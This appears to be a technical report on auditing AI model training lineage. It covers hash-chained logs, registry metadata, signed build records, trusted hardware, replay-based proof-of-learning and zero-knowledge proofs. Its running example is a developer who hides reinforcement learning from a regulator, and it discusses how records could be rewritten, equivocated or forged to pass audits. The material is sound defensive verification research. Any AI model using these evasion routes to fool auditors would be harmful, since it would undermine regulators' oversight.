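An anchor protects only the entries logged before it. If the developer anchors its log at P100 on 1 March and next on 1 April, after A6, it can rewrite A1 to A6 throughout March. If the only anchor is made on the day the audit begins, the developer can rewrite the entire history until then. There is little reason to anchor less often, since anchoring after every one of the 115 checkpoints would give the regulator less than 4 KB of digests to store. *SciCheck* (2026) requires an anchor after each epoch (a pass through the training data), so the trainer is committed before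 anyone draws the segments to be re-run.

An anchor also sets only a latest possible date. To show that a record is no older than a certain day, the developer has to include something it couldn't have known earlier, such as a digest printed in that morning's newspaper. If A1's record contains the digest printed on 3 March and the regulator receives the record on 4 March, the developer must have written it between those dates. The weights of A1 could still be months older. Haber and Stornetta note that if time can pass between writing a document and stamping it, the stamp is evidence only against backdating.

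Someone may eventually find a way to produce collisions for the hash function, which is a problem for records that have to last for decades. Bayer and colleagues recommend timestamping the document and its old timestamp together under a newer method before that happens. This corrects the 1991 paper, which suggested renewing the timestamp alone. The developer would therefore have to hash its stored checkpoints again, which it can't do for any it has deleted.

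### Different histories for different readers

A developer could also commit equivocation by keeping two logs that are identical up to P100 and showing them to different parties. The regulator sees a log that continues with the declared fine-tuning, while an investor who wants to see the latest methods sees one that continues with 400 steps of reinforcement learning. Both logs have correct digests and support valid inclusion and consistency proofs. If the regulator and the investor each hold their own anchors, each log will also match the anchors of the party who sees it.

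The proofs can't detect this, because each covers only one version of the log. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest log can get around their auditing in this way, and so treat each log as a trusted third party. Readers can detect the deception by comparing the log heads they have received. The developer signs a log head each time the log grows, and it contains the current root and the number of records. If the regulator and the investor both hold a signed head for 102 records and the roots differ, the two signatures prove that the developer kept two histories. If one head covers 102 records and the other 108, the regulator and the investor can ask for a consistency proof between them, which the developer can't produce if the heads come from different histories.

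Engineers call this exchange of heads gossip, and the certificate specification leaves its details open. Crosby and Wallach require anyone who submits an event to pass the resulting signed head to auditors immediately, and they assume that at least one auditor is honest. Gossip suits website certificates, which have many readers, but an AI developer might show its log to a single regulator, who would have nobody to compare heads with. Publishing every head in one place where all readers see the same thing would then be better, and Crosby and Wallach also mention this alternative. A head reveals little more than the number of records, so protecting trade secrets is a poor reason to refuse. *Secure History Preservation through Timeline Entanglement* (Maniatis and Baker, 2002) describes how to link the histories of services that distrust one another. Competing AI developers could adapt this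 idea by recording each other's latest heads in their own logs.

Comparing heads works only if the readers know they are looking at the same log. A developer could open a second log under another name and key, and the two heads would not contradict each other. A regulator would need to require one registered log per developer.

### The limits of a verified chain

If every digest in the example passes its check, the roots match frequent anchors, and all readers hold the same heads, the auditor knows what each record contained when the developer anchored it. The auditor also knows the order in which the developer entered the records, which may differ from the order in which training took place, and that nobody has since altered, removed or inserted a record in the anchored part of the log.

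The auditor still doesn't know whether the declared training produced the weights. If A1's record leaves out the 400 hidden steps of reinforcement learning, the chain preserves that false record unchanged. Crosby and Wallach accept the same limit for logs in general, since a malicious client can submit garbage and the log will store it.

Xu and colleagues also write that their training ledger establishes "record integrity rather than proving the computational correctness of the underlying training". Their auditor recomputes the dataset digest, follows the chain to its end, compares the first and last parameter commitments with the expected models, and checks that the evaluation results match the entries. A developer that hid the 400 steps could pass all four checks. The prototype also leaves outside anchoring for future work, so a trainer could rebuild the whole ledger. The experiments used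 a logistic regression with 256 features, trained on 12 examples per subject, so the results are weak evidence of how such a ledger would work for a large language model.

An anchored chain makes a false record harder to defend later. Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, argue for commitment in advance, partly because tests on a finished model can't reliably establish whether a particular data record was used in training. In the example, the developer has to anchor A1's weights together with data and settings that would not have produced them, before it knows which edges the auditor will test. If the auditor replays the edge from P100 to A1, the developer can't substitute other data or settings to explain the mismatch.

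## Lineage metadata in model registries and signed build records

Most lineage records come from software that training teams already use to track their experiments, so nobody writes the example's 115 records by hand. But people still have to supply some of the most important fields.

### How a registry records an edge

MLflow, an open-source program, and Weights & Biases, a commercial service, combine an experiment tracker with a model registry. The tracker logs each run, and the registry catalogues numbered versions of models that are ready for others to use. An artefact is any file or set of files that a run uses or produces, such as a dataset or a checkpoint.

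In Weights & Biases, a script declares an input with one command and saves an output with another. The service then draws one arrow from the input to the run and a second from the run to the output, and together these make up an edge of the lineage graph. This is roughly what a registry would hold about the released model R:

| Field | Example for R | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Run identifier | 8c41f0 | Software |
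| Start and end times | 3 April, 09:12 to 10:40 | Software |
| Code version | Git commit 5be2 | Software, if the script is in a Git repository |
| Input artefact | M | A line that a person writes in the script |
| Output artefact | R | A line that a person writes in the script; software adds a checksum |
| Operation | "Quantise to 4 bits" | A person, usually in the run's name or tags |
| Version | 7 | Software |
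| Alias | "production" | A person or a release script |
| Release | Public name and date | A person, often outside the registry |

An alias is a label that the team can move from one version to another, so an auditor should note the version number or, better, the digest.

The parent checkpoint is one of the fields that depend on a person to record them correctly. If a script opens a checkpoint straight from disk without declaring it, the lineage graph has no edge to the parent. If the script declares one checkpoint and opens another, the edge is wrong. In MLflow, the run identifier is optional when someone registers a model version, so a version can also lack a run or point to the wrong one. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) adds that experiment trackers typically provide only unauthenticated metadata, which makes them a weak basis for trust in a training pipeline.

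### A correct edge and a mistaken one

The edge from M to R is correct because the script downloaded M from the registry, computed its digest, declared it as the input and saved R. An auditor can rerun the conversion and compare digests.

Suppose the registry lists P100 as the parent of B1, the first checkpoint of the conversation branch, but the job started from P99. The engineer had entered P100 in the settings, but it was still uploading when the job began, so the training program loaded the newest complete checkpoint it could find. The run identifier, times, code version and B1's digest are all correct. The hash chain also verifies, because B1's record contains the digest of P100's record.

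Several kinds of evidence could expose the mistake. The storage log might show that the job read P99's files, or that it loaded its weights at 14:05, before P100's upload finished at 14:20. If the loader computed a digest of the weights in memory, that digest would match P99's. If none of this evidence survives, the auditor can replay the segment from each checkpoint and see which replay produces B1.

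Starting 2,000 steps early probably makes little difference to the finished model. But the same kind of wrong edge could hide the 400 steps of reinforcement learning if the job declared P100 but loaded a later, undeclared checkpoint. A team can prevent honest mistakes by having one function load the weights and record their digest, though a dishonest developer can rewrite that function.

### What uploaders declare on Hugging Face

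Public models have a simpler form of lineage metadata. On Hugging Face, an uploader can fill in a "base model" field in the model card, the page that describes the model. The site labels the new model's relation to its base model as one of four types: fine-tune, adapter (a small set of extra weights trained while the base model's stay frozen), merge or quantised. If the uploader doesn't specify the relation, the site infers it.

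*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) used these fields to draw family trees from a snapshot of 1.86 million models. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 146 declared descendants over five generations. Only 2 of its 18 children had children of their own.

The four relations are too coarse to answer the auditor's question. A model would count as a fine-tune whether it went through reinforcement learning or had only supervised fine-tuning or continued pretraining. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) relied on four trained annotators for details missing from the site's metadata and model cards. It attributed 21% of downloads to models made by supervised fine-tuning and 16% to those made by continued pretraining.

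Most models on the site have no declared parent. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) reports that fewer than 30% declared one, at a time when the site hosted over 1.5 million models. Not all of the other entries are incomplete, because a model trained from random weights has no parent to declare. Links to training data are often missing too. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) covers the models with at least one "like" in August 2025 and their declared ancestors, 152,246 in total. Only 39,942 of these, about 26%, could be linked to a dataset.

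It is harder to find out how often a declared parent is wrong. The closest figure to an error rate comes from *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024), which examined over 800,000 models. About 36% had no card. The researchers used a language model, Llama 3, to check the remaining cards, and it found no useful information about the base model in about 35% of them. Many of the roughly 330,000 informative cards left named only the root of the family, not the immediate parent. From a manual check of 500 random cards, the researchers estimated that fewer than half of the informative ones named the parent, which would be about a fifth of all models. In the example, a card that gave P100 as the source of R would omit both fine-tuning branches and the merge.

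Horwitz and colleagues state that over 60% of models have no model card, but elsewhere in the same paper they say over 50%. Laufer and colleagues found cards for 67% of models. The 60% figure may come from the 2024 study, where it included models with uninformative cards as well as those with none.

References can also be too vague to follow. Jewitt and colleagues found 12,514 different dataset names in the models they examined but could match only 10,193 to a dataset. The others often failed to match because the uploader had left out the organisation's name. A base-model entry has a related weakness, since it contains a repository name instead of a digest, and the repository's files can change.

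Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) present *modelDNA*, a tool that infers a model's ancestry from its weights. They describe the base-model field as optional and unverified, so instead of relying on the field, they tested the tool on 15 models whose parentage the publishing organisations had documented. Checking the field's accuracy across the whole site would require similar independent evidence for a large random sample.

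Software now writes some of this metadata. According to Laufer and colleagues, about 30% of derived models have cards marked as automatically generated. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a small chatbot's configuration file, in which one field reads "microsoft/DialoGPT-small", apparently the model the chatbot started from. A name that software records when it loads a model is better evidence than one typed from memory, but the uploader can still edit the file.

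Ajibode and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict missing metadata using configuration files and tags. In a sample of 317,133 language models, over half lacked a licence or a stated method of derivation. The predicted values raised the number of chains they could trace by method from 31,795 to 131,788. This gives a better picture of the site as a whole, but an auditor can't treat a predicted link as evidence about a single model.

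A blank base-model field can also be filled in from the text of the model card. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) tested a simple program that searched for model names in the cards of 2,055 derived models, after the benchmark's creators had removed the structured fields. For 54.3% of the models, the names it found included the recorded base model. An auditor could also compare the text with a completed field, but the same person usually wrote both, so agreement is weak evidence that the field is correct.

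### Signed build records

In ordinary software, a build is the process that turns source code into a finished program. Build records describe this process, and developers can use the same formats for training. An in-toto attestation is a signed statement with two main parts. The subject identifies a file by its digest, and the predicate makes a claim about it. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) defines a predicate for how a build system produced the file. A simplified attestation for R, with invented digests, could look like this:

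```
subject:         R, digest 9d40
predicate type:  SLSA provenance
  build type:    quantisation
  parameters:    4 bits
  dependencies:  M, digest c7e2
                 conversion program, digest 10fb
  builder:       developer's training service
  started:       3 April, 09:12
  finished:      3 April, 10:40
```

The dependency and the subject together record the edge from M to R. Both have digests, so nobody can later attach the statement to a different pair of files. But under SLSA the list of dependencies is only best-effort, so a valid attestation may leave out an input.

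SLSA also defines levels of trust in the build system. At level 1, a record exists. At level 2, a hosted build service creates and signs the record. At level 3, the service also isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing key away from the steps that users write. This makes it hard for an engineer at the developer to forge an attestation, though the developer itself could still forge one if it ran the service.

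Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, propose signed training claims that cover the data, code, software environment, hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate), hardware and run details. They argue that developers rarely bind such claims cryptographically to the model. Their proposed gate would check the evidence before a model enters a training or deployment system, then allow the model, block it or hold it for review. Under a strict policy, the gate could have stopped the job for B1 until P100 and its attestation were available. The proposal does not yet have experimental results.

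### Ancestry in a bill of materials

A software bill of materials lists the components of a program. The two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, now also cover machine-learning models, and both can express ancestry. CycloneDX has a "pedigree" section for listing a component's ancestors. SPDX connects items with typed relationships, including "ancestor of" and "trained on".

CycloneDX 1.6 also has a field for the learning approach, with options that include supervised, self-supervised and reinforcement learning. The field takes only one value, so the auditor may not find a full answer there. A developer that used self-supervised pretraining followed by reinforcement learning could enter "self-supervised" and mention the reinforcement learning elsewhere, or not at all.

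Public models rarely come with enough information to fill in such a document. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) used an existing tool to generate CycloneDX documents from the public metadata of 97,940 Hugging Face models, which were all those with more than 100 downloads in a snapshot of 2.9 million. The tool scores each document out of 100 for how many fields it could fill, and the average was 54.3. Every document had the fields the format requires, but the model-card fields were on average only 19.5% complete. About 39% of the documents listed datasets and 25% listed hyperparameters.

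A full score would show only that every field had a value. The tool collects what uploaders have declared, so if an uploader lists the wrong parent model on Hugging Face, the bill of materials will contain the same error. Erfan and colleagues also describe AIBoMGen, which creates and signs the bill of materials during training and includes hashes of the datasets and the model. This removes some opportunities for error because nobody has to reconstruct the run from its public description.

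### Atlas: recording edges with trusted hardware

Spoczynski and colleagues at Intel Labs designed Atlas for cases in which the company running the training may be dishonest. Atlas relies on trusted execution environments, which are protected areas where a processor isolates a program from the rest of the machine and its administrator. The processor can also sign a statement identifying the software it loaded there.

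Atlas has three main components. An attestation client runs alongside the training job, a transparency log stores the client's records, and a verification service checks them. For the edge from P100 to A1, the process would be as follows:

1. The client hashes P100, the training data and the other inputs.
2. The verification service checks the signatures on the inputs, compares their digests with known good values in the log, and follows their history as far back as its policy requires.
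3. The training job runs inside the trusted environment while the client records its settings and changes of state.
4. The client hashes A1 and signs a record of the inputs, the output and the system, using a key generated in the trusted environment.
5. The record includes the hashes of the attestations for the inputs, which links it to the previous edges, and the client sends it to the log.

The trusted hardware provides evidence that a particular program ran on particular inputs. Without that evidence, the edge would depend on the developer's word alone, and a developer could permanently log a false edge. The log is an append-only Merkle tree, which makes records hard to change or remove later. A developer who used the hardware without the log could show some genuine attestations and discard the rest.

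An auditor could use Atlas to detect the 400 hidden steps by requiring an attested edge for every checkpoint. If the developer ran the reinforcement learning elsewhere, saved the result as X and fine-tuned X inside Atlas, the client would record X's digest as the input, not P100's, and X would have no attestation of its own. The developer could instead put both stages into one program and call it supervised fine-tuning. The attestation would correctly identify the program, but the auditor would have to read its code to discover the reinforcement learning.

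Spoczynski and colleagues claim that the log makes undeclared dependencies and intentional omissions detectable. They support this with a security analysis but report no experiment in which a dishonest producer tries to deceive the system.

The prototype works with Kubeflow, which manages machine-learning pipelines. It uses Intel TDX for the trusted environment and an extended version of Rekor, Sigstore's public log. The records follow C2PA, a standard originally developed to show where photographs and videos came from. In tests that fine-tuned the older language model BERT and a model that ranks search results, training overhead stayed below 8%, and verification time grew in proportion to model size. Reusing earlier results and checking components in parallel cut verification time by up to half.

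Spoczynski and colleagues call these measurements preliminary, and the tests were small. The versions of the ranking model were based on models with about 2 billion weights, while the example model has 405 billion. Training on that scale also requires many machines, and they leave coordinating several trusted environments to future work. Most of the computation would run on GPUs, where they say support for attestation is still a problem.

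Atlas also assumes that the transparency service and the verifiers are honest and that the hardware has no known vulnerabilities. It excludes physical attacks and side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from clues such as timing or power use. Excluding physical attacks seriously limits Atlas for this audit, because a developer that trains in its own data centre has unrestricted physical access to the machines.

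### What the law asks about a model's ancestors

Legal documentation rules require much less detail than a lineage graph contains. Under the EU's AI Act (2024), the provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. Annex XI requires a description of the training process, including methods and techniques, and information about where the data came from. For models with systemic risk, the documentation must also describe adaptations such as alignment and fine-tuning, where applicable. The annex does not require a list of checkpoints or their digests.

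The EU's voluntary code of practice for these models (2025) comes with a documentation form that does cover ancestors. A provider that made its model by modifying or fine-tuning general-purpose models already on the market should list their names and, where necessary, their versions. P100 was never on the market, so the developer in the example could write "N/A" instead of listing it.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) requires developers to publish a report for each new frontier model and each substantially modified version of an existing one. The report must include the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions on use, but not the model's parent. A developer still needs to know a model's history to determine whether the law covers it, because the threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations applies to the total for the original training run and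 any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer.

Another California law, AB 2013 (2024), requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, and to do so again when they release a substantially modified version, which can include a retrained or fine-tuned one. The required summary covers the datasets, not the earlier model that the developer modified.

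## Testing whether training really leads from one checkpoint to the next

Even a developer that documents far more than these laws require could describe training that never took place. In the example, the auditor could expose the 400 hidden steps of reinforcement learning by replaying the training recorded for the edge from P100 to A1. But a replay rarely reproduces the weights exactly, even when the record is accurate, and pretraining costs so much that an auditor can replay only a small part of it.

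### Proof-of-learning

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, turned replay into a formal protocol. They wanted to settle disputes in which two parties both claim to have trained a model, and to let a company check the work of outsiders it pays to do part of its training. In both situations, the trainer has to convince a verifier that it did the computation that led to the final weights. It therefore keeps a log of:

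- the weights, every k steps
- the position in the dataset of every example in every batch
- a hash of those examples
- the learning rate and other settings at each step

The trainer encrypts the log so that only the verifier can read it, signs it, and publishes or timestamps it. The trainer can keep the dataset private until the verifier asks for particular batches, because the hashes already commit the trainer to those batches.

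The verifier begins with the initial weights. If the trainer says they were random, the verifier runs a statistical test on each layer to check that they fit the stated distribution. If training started from an existing model, the trainer must supply a proof for that model too, and so on back to random weights. Without these checks, a thief could train a stolen model for a few more steps and pass off the stolen weights as a random starting point. In the example, the proof for A1 to A6 would depend on the proof for P0 to P100. An honest trainer's chance of passing the whole chain is the product of its chances of passing each proof, so if each of three proofs passes 98% of the time, the chain passes about 94% of the time.

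Next, the verifier measures how far the weights moved in each segment and replays the segments with the largest movements in each epoch. It accepts a segment if

distance(W′, W) ≤ δ

where W′ is the result of the replay, W is the logged result and δ is the tolerance. Jia and colleagues chose the largest movements because honest updates tend to be small, so a cheat's errors should be easiest to detect there. This rule would not necessarily lead an auditor to the edge from P100 to A1. Reinforcement learning often uses a small learning rate, and 400 steps of it might move the weights less than an ordinary stretch of pretraining.

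The protocol was meant to ensure that producing a false log took at least as much computation as honest training. According to *SciCheck*, later researchers showed that false logs made with less computation could pass the original check. More recent designs still rely on replay but change how the verifier chooses segments and compares results.

### Why an honest replay gives different weights

Computers round after each floating-point addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. In bfloat16, for example, adding 0.003 to 1 gives 1, and adding another 0.003 gives 1 again. But adding the two small numbers first gives 0.006, and adding that to 1 gives about 1.008, the next number above 1 that bfloat16 can represent.

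A GPU splits long sums among thousands of threads, and the order in which it combines their results can vary. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) describes another cause of varying order, called auto-tuning. Machine-learning software often tests the speed of several versions of an operation and uses the fastest, so the same program may add numbers in a different order on another GPU, or even on the same one the next day. Each training step starts from the weights the last step produced, so small differences from these changes in order carry over and can grow during a segment.

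Researchers disagree about how much difference a verifier should accept. Suliman and colleagues report that Baluta and colleagues would allow none, arguing that floating-point operations are deterministic. Suliman and colleagues reply that this is possible if the verifier has the original hardware and software, but otherwise impractical and often impossible.

A developer can force its software to be deterministic, but the software then runs more slowly. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report a slowdown of 1.6 to 8.2% for a Llama model with 7 billion weights on eight H100s. Performance drops much more when a developer splits individual layers between GPUs, as developers commonly do for very large models. Current deterministic settings then lose 64 to 89% of the bandwidth between the GPUs.

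Deterministic software can't prevent hardware faults either. Processors occasionally produce a wrong result without reporting an error. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite studies in which this happens about once in every 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours. They estimate that training a model with 405 billion weights takes about 10 million GPU-hours, which would mean 100 to 1,000 such errors, or an average of one to ten in each of the example's 100 pretraining segments. Some errors would have no effect on the weights, but a verifier who insisted on identical digests might still reject most of an honest pretraining run. A dishonest developer could also blame a deliberate change on faulty hardware, and telling the two apart is still an open problem.

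The auditor therefore usually needs a tolerance. Honestly trained segments will fail if it is too small, while a cheat can hide a change within one that is too large. A sensible way to set it is to replay segments already known to be honest, using several kinds of GPU, and choose a value just above the largest difference observed.

The size of the tolerance also affects whether a developer can lie about its training data. In data forging, a trainer presents real checkpoints but claims they came from examples other than the ones actually used. The developer in the example might do this to pass off answers from a competitor's chatbot as the work of hired experts. Suliman and colleagues found that existing forgeries produce errors that are often several orders of magnitude larger than those from an honest replay, so a verifier with a well-calibrated tolerance would detect them. They suspect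 that finding an exact forgery made of valid examples may be computationally infeasible, but they have not proved it.

### How many segments to replay

Suppose a record has N segments, of which k are false, and the auditor replays m segments chosen at random. If replay always exposes a false segment, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − C(N − k, m) / C(N, m)

where C(N, m) is the number of ways to choose m segments from N. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no false segment. For a record of 100 segments, the formula gives these chances of detection:

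| False segments | 10 replayed | 30 replayed | 50 replayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| 3 | 27% | 66% | 88% |
| 10 | 67% | 98% | 99.9% |

Sampling works well against a developer that faked much of its training. If ten of 100 segments are false, the auditor needs to replay only 25, chosen at random, to have a 95% chance of catching at least one. If only one segment is false, the auditor would have to replay 95 to have the same chance of catching it.

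The example developer hid all of its reinforcement learning in one of the graph's 112 training edges. The auditor can check the merge and the quantisation by recomputing them, so only the training edges need sampling. A random sample of ten would include the false edge only 9% of the time.

The auditor should therefore replay short fine-tuning stages in full. If each of the 12 fine-tuning segments has 100 steps, they total 1,200 steps, fewer than the 2,000 in a single pretraining segment. Suppose pretraining cost $100 million, the budget that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues assume for a model of this size. Replaying one pretraining segment would then cost about $1 million, and replaying all the fine-tuning would cost about $600,000 if its steps cost the same. The auditor should also always replay the segment from P99 to P100, because otherwise the developer could hide the extra steps at the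 end of pretraining instead. The auditor can then replay a random sample of the remaining segments.

Replaying more segments also causes more false alarms. If an honest segment fails 1% of the time, ten replays produce at least one failure about 10% of the time, and replaying all 112 training edges does so about 68% of the time. Before accusing the developer, the auditor should repeat a failed replay, if possible on the developer's original hardware.

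### Three designs from 2026

*Training Witnesses*, *SciCheck* and *OVIG* all combine commitments with replay of a random sample.

| | *Training Witnesses* | *SciCheck* | *OVIG* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Research claims, including pretraining | Scientific workflows | Outsourced fine-tuning |
| Models tested | 100 million to 2 billion weights | 100,000 to 500,000 weights | Up to 4 billion weights, mostly training about 25 million of them |
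| Amount replayed | 1% of updates | 10 segments of 50 steps | 5% of intervals, in the main cost estimate |
| Reported cost | At most 1.19 times the training time and 1.11 times the memory | 1.5 to 2.3 times one retraining | 14.3% more computation than unverified training |
| Main trust assumption | The trainer can't forge a protected program | The verifier follows the protocol | Most committee members are honest, and so was the calibration |

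*Training Witnesses* describes a method for checking training as it runs. At every update, an attestation program on the trainer's machines records hashes of the batch and the optimiser state, along with sketches of the weights before and after the update. Each sketch is a hash of certain weighted sums of the weights, which the program can compute quickly enough to keep up with training. A verifier can later use the sketches to check that a checkpoint belongs at a particular place in the record. The program also repeats about 1% of the updates, chosen at random, and compares the results.

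If this record listed the 400 steps of reinforcement learning as ordinary updates, repeating a random 1% of updates would have about a 98% chance (1 − 0.99⁴⁰⁰) of including at least one of them. A single false update would have only a 1% chance of being repeated. In the experiments, checking at this rate detected changes to the training data with near certainty whenever they were large enough to poison a model.

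Those results depend on the attestation program working as intended on machines that the trainer controls. The formal proofs assume a cryptographic method of attestation, but the practical version uses obfuscation, which scrambles the program's code to make it hard to read or alter. That may be enough for a research leaderboard, one of the system's intended uses. It is a much weaker safeguard against a large AI developer, which has skilled engineers and might save millions by breaking it. The tests also used only one or two GPUs, so they provide little evidence about how the system would work on a cluster of thousands.

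In *SciCheck*, the verifier first trains a reference model under the same declared settings, which accounts for most of the computation. It uses this run to judge whether the trainer's gradient statistics look normal, then replays ten randomly chosen segments. The system rejected every run in which the trainer had corrupted the labels or tampered with the gradients throughout. But when the trainer had skipped the end of training and filled in the record with invented data, the system accepted 31 to 47% of runs missing a tenth of the training, 2 to 4% of those missing three tenths, and none of those missing half. The statistical detectors could not tell these runs from genuine ones, so only the replays caught them. A single altered segment had a 1.5 to 12% chance of being detected.

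These models are roughly 800,000 times smaller than the one in the example, so the experiments are better evidence for the sampling arithmetic than for the compute needed to audit a large model. The experiments also show how a loose tolerance can weaken replay. On the image classifier, the tolerance reached 84% of the distance the weights moved during a segment, and one segment passed although the trainer had computed only 35 of its 50 steps.

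*SciCheck* is designed to reveal the chosen segments after each epoch, so once all ten have appeared, the trainer knows that nobody will check the rest of the run. The paper's remedy is to decide separately for each segment whether to replay it, so the trainer can't predict later choices from earlier ones. The protocol also doesn't check that each segment starts where the previous one ended, or that the last one leads to the submitted model, but a chained lineage record makes both easy to check.

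*OVIG* has the verifier compare gradients instead. After the provider has committed to its checkpoints, a committee picks some training intervals at random and replays them. It then runs the same batch through the provider's weights and its own. The two sets of gradients may differ only within limits measured beforehand by replaying honest training on different GPUs. The tests used ten GPU models, including one from AMD.

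The gradient comparison was more sensitive than the distance between weights. In tests of a targeted manipulation of Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, the weight distance detected every manipulation when the verifier compared every step, but none with intervals of 2,000 steps, the length of the example's pretraining segments. The gradient comparison detected all of them at both lengths. It wrongly rejected at most 1.1% of honest intervals in a test that applied limits measured on one dataset to training on another.

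Longer intervals save a great deal of storage. In a modelled run of a million steps, lengthening the interval from one step to 2,000 cut the provider's stored evidence from 90.6 TiB to 46.5 GiB. The 14.3% cost estimate also comes from this modelled run and excludes the initial calibration.

Because *OVIG* checks only a sample, it relies on the provider losing a deposit if it fails an audit. Leaving out training costs and payments, its formula says that cheating doesn't pay if the penalty exceeds

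(1 − p)V / (p − f)

where V is the value of cheating, p is the chance of detection and f is the chance of wrongly rejecting honest work. Suppose the example developer would save $1 million by avoiding the extra tests for models trained with reinforcement learning. With a 5% chance of detection and a 0.5% chance of false rejection, the penalty would have to exceed $21 million. Raising the chance of detection to 95% by replaying the fine-tuning whole would bring this down to about $53,000.

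### Proving training without revealing it

Verifiers in *SciCheck* and *OVIG* see the weights and data of every segment they replay, which an AI developer may refuse to allow. A zero-knowledge proof would let the developer convince an auditor that it ran a computation correctly without revealing the weights or data. The auditor would not have to repeat the computation or trust a protected program on the developer's machines.

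These proofs are currently very slow. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that VeriLoRA, a system for proving the training of small adapters, takes about 250 seconds per step for a model with 13 billion weights. At that speed, proving 2,000 steps would take almost six days. Most such systems also replace floating-point arithmetic with exact arithmetic that suits the proofs, so the computation they prove differs slightly from the one the GPUs performed.

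In an assessment of how to verify international AI agreements, Baker and colleagues consider zero-knowledge proofs promising but impractical for the largest models. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that Baker's group estimates an overhead of about 500,000 times the cost of training and expects that the developer would have to reveal its model's architecture.

In their June 2026 blueprint, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues accept this as a fair description of existing systems but argue that another approach could avoid both problems. It would work roughly as follows:

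1. Before training, the developer commits to a private specification of the training step, the dataset and the initial weights.
2. The auditor picks random examples, and the developer proves that it carried out one full training step on them. This ties the specification to a real computation.
3. At every step, the developer publishes Merkle roots of intermediate results from each layer.
4. A device that the auditor installs records hashes of the traffic between the machines.
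5. The developer keeps the weights from the last 100 steps in the 81 TB rolling window mentioned earlier.
6. The auditor picks a step. The developer runs it again and proves that the results match the published roots, the recorded traffic and the specification.

The network device provides evidence from outside the developer's control. Without it, the developer could publish consistent commitments for a computation that never took place. But the device can't observe traffic between GPUs in the same machine.

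The blueprint saves most of its computation by checking samples. For each large matrix multiplication, the auditor checks 4,605 randomly chosen numbers in the result. If at least 1% of the numbers are wrong, the chance of missing them all is at most about 1 in 10²⁰. If only 0.01% are wrong, the auditor would miss them all about 63% of the time.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put the training overhead at 2 to 10%, mostly from making training deterministic. This figure excludes the computation needed to produce the proofs, so it is consistent with the 500,000-fold estimate. Under their assumptions, proving one step of a model with 405 billion weights would take a cluster of 1,024 GPUs about seven hours. Proving all 200,000 steps of the example's pretraining would take about 165 years, so the developer could prove only the few steps that the auditor selects.

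These numbers are largely estimates. The figure for the slowdown from determinism comes from a model with 7 billion weights and excludes the further slowdown from splitting layers between GPUs. Nobody has yet proved the gradient calculation for a complete language model in the GPU's own arithmetic, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say that a fundamental obstacle to doing so would force them to redesign the protocol. They list 13 open problems and hope to have a working prototype in about three years. Until somebody has proved the calculation this way for at least a small model, the sceptical assessment is the better guide to what an auditor can use.

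The blueprint doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, in which a small network decides which parts of the model process each token. Its other major omission is reinforcement learning. A developer could use the proposed system to show that a committed run contained no reinforcement learning, which is close to the claim in the example. But the proof would cover only that run, and the developer could have trained the model further elsewhere.

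### Why reinforcement learning is harder to replay

In pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, the developer can choose every batch before training begins. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on answers it generates during the run, so a replay has to either generate the same answers or take them from a log.

Generating the model's training answers again is difficult because a tiny numerical difference can change a whole answer. To choose each token, the program draws a random number and compares it with the model's probabilities. Suppose that during training the model gave "yes" a probability of 0.5001 and "no" the rest, and the program drew 0.50005. The draw was below 0.5001, so the program chose "yes". If rounding lowers the probability to 0.5000 in the replay, the same draw gives "no". The rest of the answer will then probably differ too, perhaps earning a different reward and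 pushing the weights in another direction. A tolerance set for ordinary rounding differences won't cover that change in the weights.

Training is also harder to reproduce when the model uses tools. A model learning to program may download software packages, search the web or run tests with a time limit. If someone reruns the training three months later, a package may have a new version, a web page may have disappeared, and a test that barely finished in time may time out on a slower machine.

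Large training systems also often use asynchronous workers. Some machines write answers while others update the weights, and neither group waits for the other. The weights may change several times between when the model starts writing an answer and when the training program receives it. The answers in each batch depend on how quickly each machine finishes, so the same program with the same seeds can produce different batches.

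Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list the seeds, sampling settings, reward and reference model among the things a developer would have to commit to. A system with tools and asynchronous workers needs a longer log:

| What to log | Why the auditor needs it |
|---|---|
| Every prompt and answer, with the probability of each token | To replay the updates without generating the answers again |
| Seeds and sampling settings, such as the temperature | To check how the program chose the tokens |
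| Digest of the checkpoint that wrote each answer | The answer may come from weights several updates old |
| The answers in each batch, in order | The order depended on how fast the workers were |
| A copy of the software environment and every tool response | Packages, web pages and response times change |
| The reward program, or the reward model's digest and its own lineage | The reward determines what the model learns |
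| Digest of the reference model | Many methods penalise the model for drifting too far from it |
| Settings of the update rule | Some methods limit how much one answer can change the model |

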